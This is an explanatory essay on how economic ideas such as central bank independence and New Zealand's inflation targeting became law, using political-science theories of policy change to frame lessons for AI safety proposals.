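# How Economic Ideas Became Government Policy, and What This Suggests for AI Safety Proposals

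## How ideas reach government: the main theories and terms

Some of the rules governments use to manage money, supervise banks and limit pollution grew out of technical ideas in economics. The usual examples are central bank independence, inflation targeting, the Basel rules on bank capital and emissions trading, though in some cases the route from theory to law was less direct than textbook accounts suggest. These examples are exceptions, since most technical papers, in economics or any other field, don't change any laws.

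Political scientists and sociologists have spent decades studying why a few ideas become government policy. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, now have a practical interest in the answer. Three of their ideas have entered law or official agreements: written safety frameworks at AI companies, legal thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and outside testing and audit. All three apply mainly to frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. Company frameworks and outside tests also depend on capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. Many other safety proposals have not come close to becoming law, and it would be useful to know whether the difference is due to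 their content, their advocates or luck.

The main theories of how ideas reach government mostly explain different parts of the process, and no single theory explains all of it. They cover when a government becomes willing to act, who presents the idea to it, and how large a change the idea requires.

### When a government is ready to act

Most discussions of timing start from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* examined health and transport policy in the United States. Kingdon borrowed from an older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers come and go more or less independently and sometimes meet. He saw three largely independent streams in government. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think they should address. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise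 and recombine proposals, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood, interest-group pressure and anything else that gives people in office a motive to act. A marked change in policy needs all three streams to meet during a brief "window of opportunity".

The streams move at very different speeds. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains that attention shifts quickly from one issue to the next, while a workable proposal takes a long time to develop. Somebody therefore has to prepare the proposal before anyone in power wants it. Policy entrepreneurs are the people or organizations that do this, investing time and reputation in getting one proposal adopted and looking for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" because skill helps them, but they do not control the conditions. Cairney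 and Zahariadis (2016) note that many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone can use them.

A small British reform illustrates this mechanism. In 1974–75, public spending in Britain rose by £4.9 billion more than published plans and announced changes could account for. Treasury civil servants had worked out a remedy before the Labour government of the day took office. Their system of "cash limits" fixed each department's budget in pounds instead of in volumes of goods and services. Hall (1993) writes in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* that they presented it to the chancellor once a suitable problem turned up. The Treasury tried the system on public building programmes and extended it widely in 1976–77.

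A focusing event is a crisis or accident that suddenly puts a problem on the political agenda. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of Kingdon and later critics, cites Thomas Birkland's 1998 finding that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether the public already cares about the area, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Some later scholars split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, from which a proposal emerges, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether it becomes policy.

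Milton Friedman, an economist who also campaigned for his ideas, came to much the same view. *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) quotes his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, where he wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought economists should develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians need one.

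Friedman's own record offers a rough test. In *Choosing Freely*, the economist Allan Meltzer counted more than twenty-five specific recommendations in *Capitalism and Freedom*. He judged that four of the proposals associated with Friedman had become policy without major change. Three of the four were important, and each came after the existing system had broken down: a floating dollar, the end of the American military draft, and the removal of limits on the interest banks could pay depositors.

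Floating exchange rates took the longest to become policy. Friedman proposed them in the early 1950s, when governments held currencies at fixed values under the Bretton Woods system, and politicians ignored the idea for years. In 1968 Meltzer and a colleague asked the organiser of a conference on monetary reform to put it on the programme. The organiser replied that floating rates were impractical, but anyone interested could discuss them during the afternoon set aside for tennis, golf and swimming. In 1971 the fixed system failed and the dollar floated, at first as a temporary measure. An attempt to fix new rates lasted less than fifteen months, and the dollar has floated since March 1973.

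Meltzer's tally only partly supports Friedman's remark. Governments cut tariffs, issued inflation-indexed bonds and auctioned long-term debt, all as Friedman wanted, without a major crisis. School vouchers won only modest support, despite a well-developed proposal and a series of official reports that used the language of crisis. If a "perceived" crisis counts, the argument also risks becoming circular, because a historian can find one behind almost any reform. Meltzer, an admirer of Friedman, concedes that deciding what counts as a success is partly subjective. A more limited claim about preparation survives these objections. Meltzer thinks a market proposal does better in a crisis if its advocates have already answered the objections to it and officials know it well enough to believe it can work.

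Kingdon's account has a similar weakness. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a tool for explaining policy under ambiguity, when people can see the same problem in more than one way, and that makes it easy to fit to nearly anything after the event. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 applications, most of them from a list compiled by a leading scholar of the approach. They found that few engaged seriously with wider theory and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. The three streams work well as a list of things to look for, but are much less useful for predicting which proposal will become policy.

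### Who carries the idea

Few legislators read technical journals, so an idea usually needs an intermediary, a person or body that carries it from researchers to policymakers. Officials, advisers, campaign groups and committees can all do this. Policy entrepreneurs are intermediaries who commit themselves to a single proposal, but some of the most effective intermediaries are whole professions.

Peter Haas (1992) gave the standard account of expert networks in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who advise governments and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a common policy project. Haas describes the mechanism as uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. A government faces a problem it does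 not understand, such as a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Raw data will not help much, so it asks specialists what the data mean. Their answer includes an explanation of cause and effect, and often a view of the country's interests. If members of the network then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their explanation becomes part of the routine work there.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), a study of nuclear arms control in the same issue, found that an American epistemic community played a key role in developing the idea of arms control and spreading it internationally. This community was really several factions with common rivals. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, later drew on this work for lessons about controlling military AI.

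Not every group of experts is an epistemic community. Haas's collection described two groups as only "epistemic-like", and its chapters on banking regulators and on the economists behind the Anglo-American postwar settlement discuss how those experts differed from the rest. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Even if a single case shows experts shaping a decision, it cannot show how often equally united networks have no influence.

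Cross-border networks rarely have the power to legislate, but they can produce soft law, meaning agreed standards with no legal force of their own. States or firms may later make these standards binding. The Basel rules on bank capital are the best-known financial example.

The sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman argued in 2014 that economists also influence policy through their profession's general authority, the official posts its members hold, and the measuring tools and ways of thinking it supplies. Their summary for general readers, OUPblog's *The Influence of Economists on Public Policy* (2015), concludes that economists matter even though policymakers often ignore their advice. For example, a minister may reject every recommendation from the government's economists and still defend the budget by its effect on growth in gross domestic product, a measure that economists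 and statisticians developed.

Tools of this kind are probably the most durable form of influence, but they are subject to Goodhart's law. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. People with a stake in the number learn to influence it, so a measure that worked well in research can become less reliable after a legislature writes it into a rule.

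### How large a change the idea demands

Hall's article, the source of the cash-limits story, is better known for sorting policy changes by depth. A government's goal might be to relieve poverty among the elderly, its instrument an old-age pension, and the setting the amount paid each week. Hall calls a change of settings alone first-order change, a new instrument for the same goal second-order change, and a change in all three third-order change.

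The distinction matters because different people make each kind of change. Hall studied British economic policy from 1970 to 1989 and found that officials controlled nearly all technical decisions. They adjusted settings in each budget and largely discounted outside groups' requests. They also led the changes of instrument, including the introduction of cash limits and, after 1981, the retreat from strict targets for money supply growth.

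Britain's move from Keynesian to monetarist policy went differently. Keynesians thought the private economy was unstable and used taxes and spending to hold unemployment down. Monetarists thought it was basically stable, blamed inflation on excessive growth of the money supply, and wanted government to control that growth and otherwise intervene little. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian theory could not readily explain, and forecasts proved wrong. Governments tried to save the old approach by controlling wages and prices, but this made it less appealing because it had promised to manage the economy without interfering in individual bargains. The Treasury lost its near-monopoly of authority, and in 1976 members of parliament forced it to publish details of its secret economic model. The argument spread to newspapers, City firms and new research institutes,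 and then to elections. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took up monetarism and won in 1979.

Hall reports that British economists remained overwhelmingly Keynesian during that change, although monetarism had substantial support among economists in the United States. A change of goals evidently required a coherent alternative and a party willing to adopt it, but not consensus among experts. A proposal that only alters a policy instrument may need little more than the support of a few officials.

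Some later findings do not fit this scheme well. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, compared budget changes at three levels of aggregation, found similar statistical patterns at each, and suggested that one process might produce all of Hall's types of change. *Paradigms and Paradox* examines the global financial crisis, a failure large enough that it should have produced third-order change. It did not, so failure can discredit a set of ideas without removing it.

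### Ideas or interests

All of these accounts assume that ideas have some influence on policy. A long tradition denies this, or nearly does, arguing that organised interests decide policy and economists provide respectable reasons afterwards.

George Stigler, Friedman's friend and colleague, made this case in 1972 at a conference for Friedman's sixtieth birthday, using the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's nineteenth-century tariffs on imported grain. Stigler thought that economists, who liked to take credit for the repeal, had at most hastened it, and that it happened because outside conditions, above all demographic ones, had changed what people stood to gain. Anna Schwartz, a monetary historian, replied twenty years later that this explanation was not compelling, and Meltzer sided with her. But Meltzer granted that Stigler had raised awkward questions. If the argument for free trade was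 so persuasive, why did Britain take seventy years to accept it, and why did it fail to persuade other governments?

A more recent version of the charge concerns economists inside government. The LPE Project's *When It Comes to the History of Economics* describes part of their work as "channeling the inclinations of those in power". By contrast, the economist Dani Rodrik argues in Project Syndicate's *The Tyranny of Political Economy* that political power and a shortage of good ideas both limit economic change.

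Both views are consistent with an economist proposing a policy and a government later adopting it, so telling them apart requires comparison. Haas's method was to compare countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not, and to follow policymakers' beliefs in one country over time. If countries with similar interests chose different policies depending on which experts they heard, ideas mattered. Stigler's explanation looks better if the same idea was available everywhere but governments adopted it only where the balance of winners and losers had shifted. Details also help distinguish the two views, particularly features of a policy that no powerful group had asked for and decisions that rested on a mistake.

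In one example from Hall's material, Britain's big high-street banks had lobbied for years against limits on their lending. The Bank of England agreed to replace those limits in 1971, but only after its own studies wrongly concluded that the public's demand for money was stable enough to control through interest rates. The broad money supply rose by 60 per cent in 1972–73, and the authorities brought back direct controls in 1973. The banks' lobbying explains why there was pressure for the reform, but not why it happened in 1971.

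Monetarism, by contrast, gave Conservatives a new rationale for things they already wanted, lower public spending and weaker trade unions. But the Thatcher government also adopted a published target for the growth of the money supply, which a general wish for a smaller state does not require. This fits G. John Ikenberry's chapter in Haas's collection, which suggests that experts influence the form a policy takes, while the distribution of power strongly affects how far governments follow them.

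The two explanations are harder to separate with AI. Signé cites research that calls the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs", because they draw attention to some problems over others, offer their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. Companies with a stake in the rules also employ many of the people best qualified to advise on them.

### Questions for each case

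These theories suggest a common set of questions for the economic ideas and the AI safety ideas alike.

- What was the idea in its original form, and did it come before the policy or afterwards, as an explanation of something officials were already doing?
- Who carried it into government, and what did they stand to gain?
- Which crisis helped, if any, and was the proposal ready when the crisis came?
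- What made it credible to people who could not check the technical argument themselves?
- How many years passed between the first clear statement and adoption? Floating exchange rates needed about twenty.
- What did officials, legislators or lobbyists alter on the way?
- Did it last? The Bank of England's 1971 reform barely survived two years, and the floating dollar is still here.

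## Central bank independence: from a theory of broken promises to law

A central bank is independent when the law prevents the government from dictating its decisions or dismissing its officials. Germany gave its central bank independence in 1957, two decades before economists developed the theory that textbooks often present as the clear source of such laws. Economists explained in 1977 and 1983 why elected governments tend to produce too much inflation. The first of these theorists recommended a different remedy from the one that another economist proposed in 1985 and many countries adopted in the 1990s.

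### Why a government breaks its promise

The theory came out of the inflation of the 1970s. Consumer prices in eighteen industrial countries rose by an average of 3.5 per cent a year in the 1960s and 9.7 per cent in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*. Governments repeatedly said they would bring inflation down, and mostly failed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a competent, honest government that wants exactly what its citizens want can end up with too much inflation.

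Economists were borrowing optimal control theory, a method for choosing the best action at each moment in a changing system. Kydland and Prescott originally set out to show that it worked even when the public forecasts policy intelligently. They noticed a flaw and thought it minor, but changed their minds largely because of criticism from the economist Christopher Sims.

The flaw was time inconsistency: a policy that is best to announce today may no longer be best to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. The government announces that it will not pay for dams there, but once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost. People who foresee this build anyway, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. After an invention exists, it would be efficient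 to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Nobody seriously proposes running patent law by choosing whatever looks best at the time, and Kydland and Prescott thought it equally absurd to run monetary policy that way.

In the monetary version, workers and firms agree wages in advance, using the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, wages buy less, labour becomes cheaper for firms, and they hire more people and produce more. In symbols:

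y = y* + a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, y* its normal level, π inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected, and a the strength of the effect. The government dislikes inflation and would also like output to exceed its normal level by some amount k. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, justify this wish by pointing out that taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the efficient level. They also gave the government's aims the squared form that later economists adopted. Both papers use unemployment, but the version with output works the same way:

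loss = π² + λ(y − y* − k)²

The number λ is the weight the government puts on output compared with inflation. Suppose λ = 1, a = 1 and k = 3, with everything in percentage points.

1. The government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and it keeps its word. Output is normal, and the loss is 0 + 9 = 9.
2. Once people have signed wage contracts on that basis, the government can choose again. Its best choice is now inflation of 1.5 per cent, which raises output by 1.5 and cuts the loss to 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. Even a benevolent government would break the promise.
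3. People can work this out. If they expect 1.5 per cent, the government's best choice is 2.25, and if they expect 2.25, it is 2.625. The sequence settles at 3 per cent, where a further surprise would cost more than it gained.
4. Everyone now expects 3 per cent and gets it. Output is back to normal, and the loss is 9 + 9 = 18.

In general, for any given expected inflation rate πᵉ, the government minimises its loss by choosing π = λa[k − a(π − πᵉ)]. People forecast correctly, so πᵉ = π, and inflation is λak with no extra output. A government that cares more about jobs therefore gets more inflation and the same number of jobs. It also cannot easily end this inflation by itself. If it held inflation at zero while people still expected 3 per cent, output would fall 3 points below normal and the loss would be 36.

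Barro and Gordon used the model to explain how governments actually behaved, including their continued attempts to fight unemployment with faster money growth. The explanation assumes that k is above zero, since a government content with normal output has no reason to surprise anyone, and that the government treats each year's choice separately. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, another article by Barro and Gordon, showed that a government dealing repeatedly with the same public might restrain itself to protect its reputation. Inflation then falls between the two outcomes, closer to the bad one if the government discounts the future heavily. Some countries might therefore get fairly low inflation without any new law.

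### Rogoff's conservative banker

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were hard to change, perhaps with a legally required delay between a decision and its effect. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two men won the Nobel prize in economics, explains that such rules have to be simple, and that a simple rule, such as a fixed exchange rate, leaves no room to respond to unforeseen events.

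Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed instead that society appoint a central banker who puts more weight on inflation, relative to employment, than society does. In the example, a banker with λ = 0.2 produces inflation of 0.2 × 1 × 3 = 0.6 per cent. Society's loss, measured with its own λ of 1, is about half what it was under the government.

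| Arrangement | Inflation | Output above normal | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of zero, believed and kept | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Promise of zero, believed and broken | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Government free to choose, public expects it | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Independent banker with λ = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 9.36 |

The drawback is that a conservative banker does less to offset shocks to output. If a jump in oil prices cuts output by 3 points after people have signed their contracts, a policymaker with λ = 1 allows an extra 1.5 points of inflation, which limits the fall in output to 1.5 points. The conservative banker allows only half a point, and output falls by 2.5. With these numbers, the conservative banker is still the better choice on average unless the standard deviation of the shocks is more than about 6 points of output, which is very large. But a banker who cared only about inflation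 would be too strict, and Rogoff showed that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite.

All this assumes that the government leaves the banker alone. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) begins with a children's story about this problem. Frog wants to stop eating cookies, so he puts them in a box, ties it with string and places it on a high shelf. At each step Toad points out that they can still get at the cookies. Likewise, a legislature that makes a central bank independent can later change the law.

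### The evidence that persuaded officials

A finance minister could not learn from Rogoff's model how much difference independence would make in practice. Economists tried to measure this by scoring central bank laws for independence and comparing the scores with inflation.

In the late 1970s, Robin Bade and Michael Parkin began comparing the central banks of twelve countries. They asked who had the final say on monetary policy, whether government officials sat on the bank's board, and whether the government appointed all of the board's members. Parkin (2012), in *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes*, recalls that inflation was significantly lower only where the bank had the final say and the government did not appoint all of the board's members. Only Germany and Switzerland had such banks. In the version of the study covering 1955 to 1983, average inflation in those two countries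 was less than half that of the other ten.

Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini scored eighteen countries on central bank independence in 1991, using data from 1950 to 1989. They separated political independence, which covered appointments and terms of office, among other things, from economic independence, which depended mainly on whether the bank had to lend to the government. According to Parkin, each extra point on the economic index was associated with inflation 1.2 percentage points lower in the 1970s and 1.9 points lower in the 1980s. Each extra point on the political index was associated with inflation 0.6 points lower in the 1970s, but had no significant effect in the 1980s.

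Cukierman and colleagues studied developing countries as well as rich ones. They coded sixteen features of central bank law in up to 72 countries over four decades, surveyed monetary specialists in 23 of them, and recorded how often central bank governors changed. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to the turnover of governors, presumably because governments there departed further from the law.

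The best-known result came from a much simpler exercise in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which averaged the Bade-Parkin and Grilli independence scores for sixteen countries and plotted them against economic results since 1955. The scores had an almost perfect negative correlation with inflation. Germany, with the top score of 4, had average inflation of 3.0 per cent from 1955 to 1988, while New Zealand, with the bottom score of 1, had 7.6 per cent. The plots for growth and unemployment showed no visible pattern, so it seemed that countries could have low inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment. Officials could understand this from the chart without following the algebra.

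Later statistical work made the result look less secure. According to the Congressional Research Service, limits on lending to the government seemed to account for most of the effect in several studies, while protections for the governor and board contributed little. It also describes a 1997 study by Jeffrey Fuhrer in which the relationship disappeared after he controlled for other economic conditions. Another 1997 study, by Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, used different controls and found a large effect in rich countries. Parkin attributes much of the correlation to the few most independent banks. Of the 384 regressions he counts in a later survey of the field, 202 found the expected significant effect.

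A deeper problem is that independence may not cause low inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that in some countries the financial sector opposes inflation strongly and effectively, and that this opposition produces both the independent bank and the low inflation. His argument resembles Stigler's about the Corn Laws. If Posen is right, a country that copies the law without the political support may see no lasting benefit. Alesina and Summers had acknowledged a similar possibility, that Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s might have made Germans want both stable prices and an independent bank to protect them.

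Comparing countries before and after a reform gets around part of this difficulty. Parkin did this for 27 advanced economies from 1980 to 2011, 15 of which had made their central banks more independent. He concluded that greater independence made inflation steadier and might have lowered it, without making output less stable. Across a wider range of countries, reform lowered inflation where politicians faced moderate constraints, but did little where the constraints were strong or weak. A plausible reason is that strongly constrained politicians already had less scope to cause inflation, while weakly constrained ones could ignore the new law. Where reform lowered inflation, government spending tended to rise. Posen's warning therefore looks right for some countries, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that the law never matters.

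### How independence became law

Officials already had an example of an independent central bank in Germany's Bundesbank. Its founding law of 1957 freed it from government instructions, twenty years before Kydland and Prescott published their mathematical model. German inflation averaged 4.9 per cent in the 1970s, about half the average for industrial countries. The model gave economists elsewhere a general reason to think that the German arrangement had helped and that other countries could copy it.

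The Bundesbank also shaped the largest single adoption of central bank independence. In 1988 the leaders of the European Community asked a committee to plan a monetary union. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, chaired it, and most of the other members were governors of national central banks. Their report of April 1989 proposed a European system of central banks, independent of governments and committed to stable prices. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, turned this into law. It barred the future European Central Bank from taking instructions and from lending to governments, and required countries that wanted to adopt the euro to make their own central banks independent.

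This committee was close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community, although its members were recommending more authority for institutions like their own. Germany's interests also mattered, because it was being asked to give up the most trusted currency in Europe, and a weaker replacement for the Bundesbank would have been hard to sell at home. The new bank's main features were already in German law, though discussions of its design may have drawn extensively on the research that Kydland and Prescott had started, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes. The best-known statistics came too late to persuade the Delors Committee. Grilli and his co-authors published theirs in October 1991, and Alesina and Summers in 1993.

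In Britain, the person who brought the idea into government is easier to identify. Ed Balls had studied at Harvard, where Lawrence Summers taught, and was a journalist at the *Financial Times* when he argued for an independent Bank of England in a 1992 pamphlet for the Fabian Society, a think tank close to the Labour Party. He later became economic adviser to Gordon Brown, Labour's spokesman on the economy. Labour won the election of 1 May 1997, and on 6 May Brown, the new chancellor, announced that the Bank would set interest rates. Parliament made the change law in 1998, twenty-one years after Kydland and Prescott's article and thirteen after Rogoff's.

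Balls fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur well, since he had the proposal ready before the window opened. The window was the 1997 election, not an inflation crisis, and the new government's problem closely matched the one the theory describes. Investors remembered the inflation of the 1970s under Labour, so a promise to keep inflation low would have reassured them less than giving up control of interest rates.

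Brown let the Bank of England decide how to achieve the goal of monetary policy, but not what the goal should be. In 1994 Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer had distinguished these two freedoms as instrument independence and goal independence. The chancellor sets the inflation target, and the Bank chooses the interest rate needed to meet it. This arrangement built on Britain's 1992 target and resembled New Zealand's Act of 1989. It relied on officials working to a published instruction and largely dropped Rogoff's idea of a banker with unusual preferences. Brown also moved bank supervision to a separate regulator, but it returned to the Bank in 2013 after that regulator's failures in the financial crisis.

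Across 154 countries, legislatures changed central bank laws 2,490 times between 1972 and 2017, but only 286 of those changes significantly altered the bank's independence. Most of the 286 increased it, with a peak in 1998 as countries prepared for the euro. Reforms were more likely after high inflation, as an account based on crises would predict. They were also more likely when a country's law lagged behind its neighbours', when it joined a currency union, or when it borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, which often attaches conditions to its loans.

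Some sociologists explain this pattern by imitation and the need to attract capital. They argue that an independent central bank became something a respectable modern state was expected to have, and that governments adopted one partly to reassure foreign investors and lenders. This explanation fits the influence of neighbours and IMF loans better than one in which each government studied time inconsistency and was convinced. It also better fits the finding by Cukierman and colleagues that legal independence in developing countries had little connection with inflation, since a law passed mainly to impress outsiders might have little effect at home. But high inflation also made reform more likely, so at least some governments were probably trying to solve the problem that the economists had described.

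Crises have also led to less independence. Reforms that reduced measured independence became more common after the financial crisis of 2007–08, mostly because governments gave central banks a larger role in supervising banks and other financial firms, a role that brings them closer to politics.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Alesina and Summers described how, under Rogoff's scheme, the typical voter wants a central banker who is stricter about inflation than they are, but after the appointment wants to dismiss the banker for being too strict. Protection from dismissal is supposed to stop voters from acting on that wish. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Act gives the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, fourteen-year terms and lets the president remove them only "for cause".

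President Donald Trump tested that protection in August 2025. The director of a federal housing agency had accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of possible mortgage fraud because she had signed documents within two weeks of each other declaring homes in two cities to be her main residence. Trump posted a letter on social media saying he was removing her for cause. Cook sued, and the lower courts kept her in office. According to Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*, Reuters later reported that other papers for one of the mortgages had described the property as a vacation home. Trump had also talked publicly about removing the chair, Jerome Powell. In late 2025 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into whether Powell had misled Congress about a building renovation. It dropped the case in April 2026, reportedly because a Republican senator was blocking Kevin Warsh's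 nomination to the Fed until it did.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to remove officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving a reason connected to their conduct. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, this overturned a 1935 precedent on which other independent agencies had relied. The same reasoning could apply to a future AI regulator built on the same pattern. In *Trump v. Cook* the Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. Before removing a Federal Reserve governor, a president must give them some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The cause must also imply that the governor is unfit for the job, and it cannot be a pretext for finding a "more congenial"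 replacement.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions and had to explain why the Fed was different. His formal explanation was that Congress had designed the First and Second Banks of the United States, which date from 1791 and 1816, to keep the currency free from political control, and that the Fed was their successor. Brookings finds this history superficial and thinks the majority was really making a judgement about policy. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh both stressed the Fed's importance to the economy and accepted the textbook argument that governments will favour growth now at the risk of inflation later. Roberts's comments also reflected outside briefs that made the modern case for independent central banks. If Brookings is right, the economic argument had become strong enough by 2026 for judges to make an exception to their own constitutional doctrine. Statistical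 studies, however, had found the least support for the protection at issue, board members' job security.

The exception rests on monetary policy, but the Fed also regulates banks. In a footnote, Roberts accepted the Fed's existing enforcement powers but warned that Congress might not be able to add new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". He did not say which powers those would be. The Court also did not settle whether a governor stays in office during a lawsuit if the president has first followed the required procedure. The White House could follow that procedure and try again to remove Cook, and a few days after the ruling Trump suggested that he might.

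## Inflation targeting: practice before theory

An independent central bank still needs a goal. Most central banks now aim for a publicly announced rate of inflation, usually 2 per cent a year, a practice called inflation targeting. New Zealand was the first to adopt it in its modern form, between 1988 and 1990. The New Zealand law drew on research about time inconsistency, but the target began with a finance minister's remark on television. Most of the theory of inflation targeting appeared several years later.

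### How New Zealand got a target

New Zealand had almost the worst inflation record in the rich world between 1970 and 1984, Don Brash recalls in *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (2013). Brash was governor of the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, from 1988 to 2002. Before the reforms, the bank had no independence. In 1981 it repeatedly warned Robert Muldoon, then both prime minister and finance minister, that inflationary pressure was building. Muldoon faced an election late that year and did not tighten policy. He won narrowly and imposed price and wage controls in 1982.

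Labour defeated Robert Muldoon in July 1984, during a run on the New Zealand dollar. Roger Douglas, the new finance minister, floated the currency, cut tariffs and subsidies, and told the Reserve Bank to concentrate on inflation. Sherwin, then a senior official of the bank, recalled in his 1999 speech *Inflation targeting* that Douglas asked officials in mid-1986 how to make monetary policy harder to manipulate for short-term political ends. They recommended giving the bank some freedom over its own operations, which was unsurprising given the academic work of the time.

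The idea of a measurable goal came from a different reform, in which the government gave the heads of public agencies more authority and held them responsible for their "outputs", the measurable goods or services each agency had to deliver. Nobody could say what a central bank's output was. Officials considered a measure of the money supply but could not find a stable relationship between it and inflation. Canada had largely met its money supply goals between 1975 and 1982, yet its inflation averaged 8 per cent. The remaining option was to judge the governor by inflation itself. Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025) quotes David Archer, a former assistant governor, who called inflation targets "the least bad of the alternatives available".

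By March 1988 annual inflation was down to 9 per cent, and Douglas worried that people would expect the government to settle for 5 to 7 per cent. He told his advisers that he needed to show he meant to go further, and they left the meeting unsure how seriously to take him. The next day, 1 April, he said in a television interview that he wanted inflation of "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent" within a couple of years. According to Sherwin, this surprised the Reserve Bank as much as everyone else.

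Officials then had to turn the remark into a policy. Price indices tend to overstate inflation, partly because they are slow to reflect improvements in quality, so the bank added a percentage point to the top of Douglas's range, making it 0 to 2 per cent. *Inflation targeting three decades on* (Brash, 2017) explains the range as true price stability plus or minus 1 per cent, "to the extent we had a rationale". Brash supports the allowance for measurement error with an estimate by an American commission that reported eight years after Douglas's interview. The deadline was set just as informally. In mid-1989 Brash thought he could get inflation below 2 per cent by March 1993. The finance minister liked the sound of "0 to 2 by '92", so he asked whether the end of 1992 might be possible.

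The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act, passed in December 1989, made price stability the main purpose of monetary policy. The old law had also listed production, trade and employment. The Reserve Bank had wanted its board to pursue a goal fixed in law, while the Treasury wanted politicians to keep some oversight. Under the compromise, the finance minister and the governor signed a public agreement on the target, and the governor alone decided how to meet it. The government could dismiss a governor who failed. When Brash, the governor, asked why the agreement was with him and not with the bank, the minister replied that the government could hardly fire the whole bank, "but we sure as hell can fire the governor!" A minister could override the target, but only openly.

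Nobody in Parliament voted against the Act, but its support was weaker than that suggests. Muldoon, who would certainly have opposed it, was in hospital, and both main parties had struggled to agree on a position. Ten of the 23 submissions to the committee examining the bill raised concerns about its single objective, and most of those wanted it to mention growth or jobs too. In his 2002 speech *Inflation targeting 14 years on*, Brash says he thinks politicians accepted an independent bank partly because an elected minister would still have a say in the target.

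### Which parts came from research

*Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018) traces the bank's independence largely to the literature on time inconsistency, and the decision to make one person responsible to the wider reform of the public sector. The inflation target came from neither, and Sherwin said that New Zealand had found its way to it "partly as a process of elimination, partly by accident", with some original thinking. *Institutional frameworks for inflation targeting* (Sherwin, 2000) adds that the system owed more to the Harvard Business School than to monetarist economists in Chicago. It also points out that the Act does not require an inflation target, so the minister and governor could have agreed on a target for the money supply or total spending instead.

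Later writers sometimes make the history tidier than it was. Haworth, Kostanyan and Laxton (2019), in *Transparent Monetary Policy*, call the framework essentially Barro and Gordon's solution to excessive inflation, which was to appoint a central banker who especially dislikes it. The dates support the insiders' account of improvisation, though insiders may enjoy telling it that way. Douglas named his figure some twenty months before Parliament passed the Act. The Act also relied on a written agreement and the threat of dismissal, rather than on the governor's own dislike of inflation.

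### Whether the announcement worked

Douglas hoped that a public target would lower people's expectations of inflation, so that wages and prices would rise more slowly without a severe recession. The evidence that this happened is weak. In December 1988, according to The Press' *Intervention denied* (1988), businesses expected inflation of 6.3 per cent over the coming year, when inflation was 5.6 per cent. Unemployment rose from 6.4 per cent in 1988 to 11 per cent in 1991, although the 1987 stock market crash and the government's other reforms probably contributed. Brash's 2002 speech cites a study by the economist Guy Debelle, which found that reducing inflation did about as much economic harm in New Zealand as in Australia, which had no target at the time.

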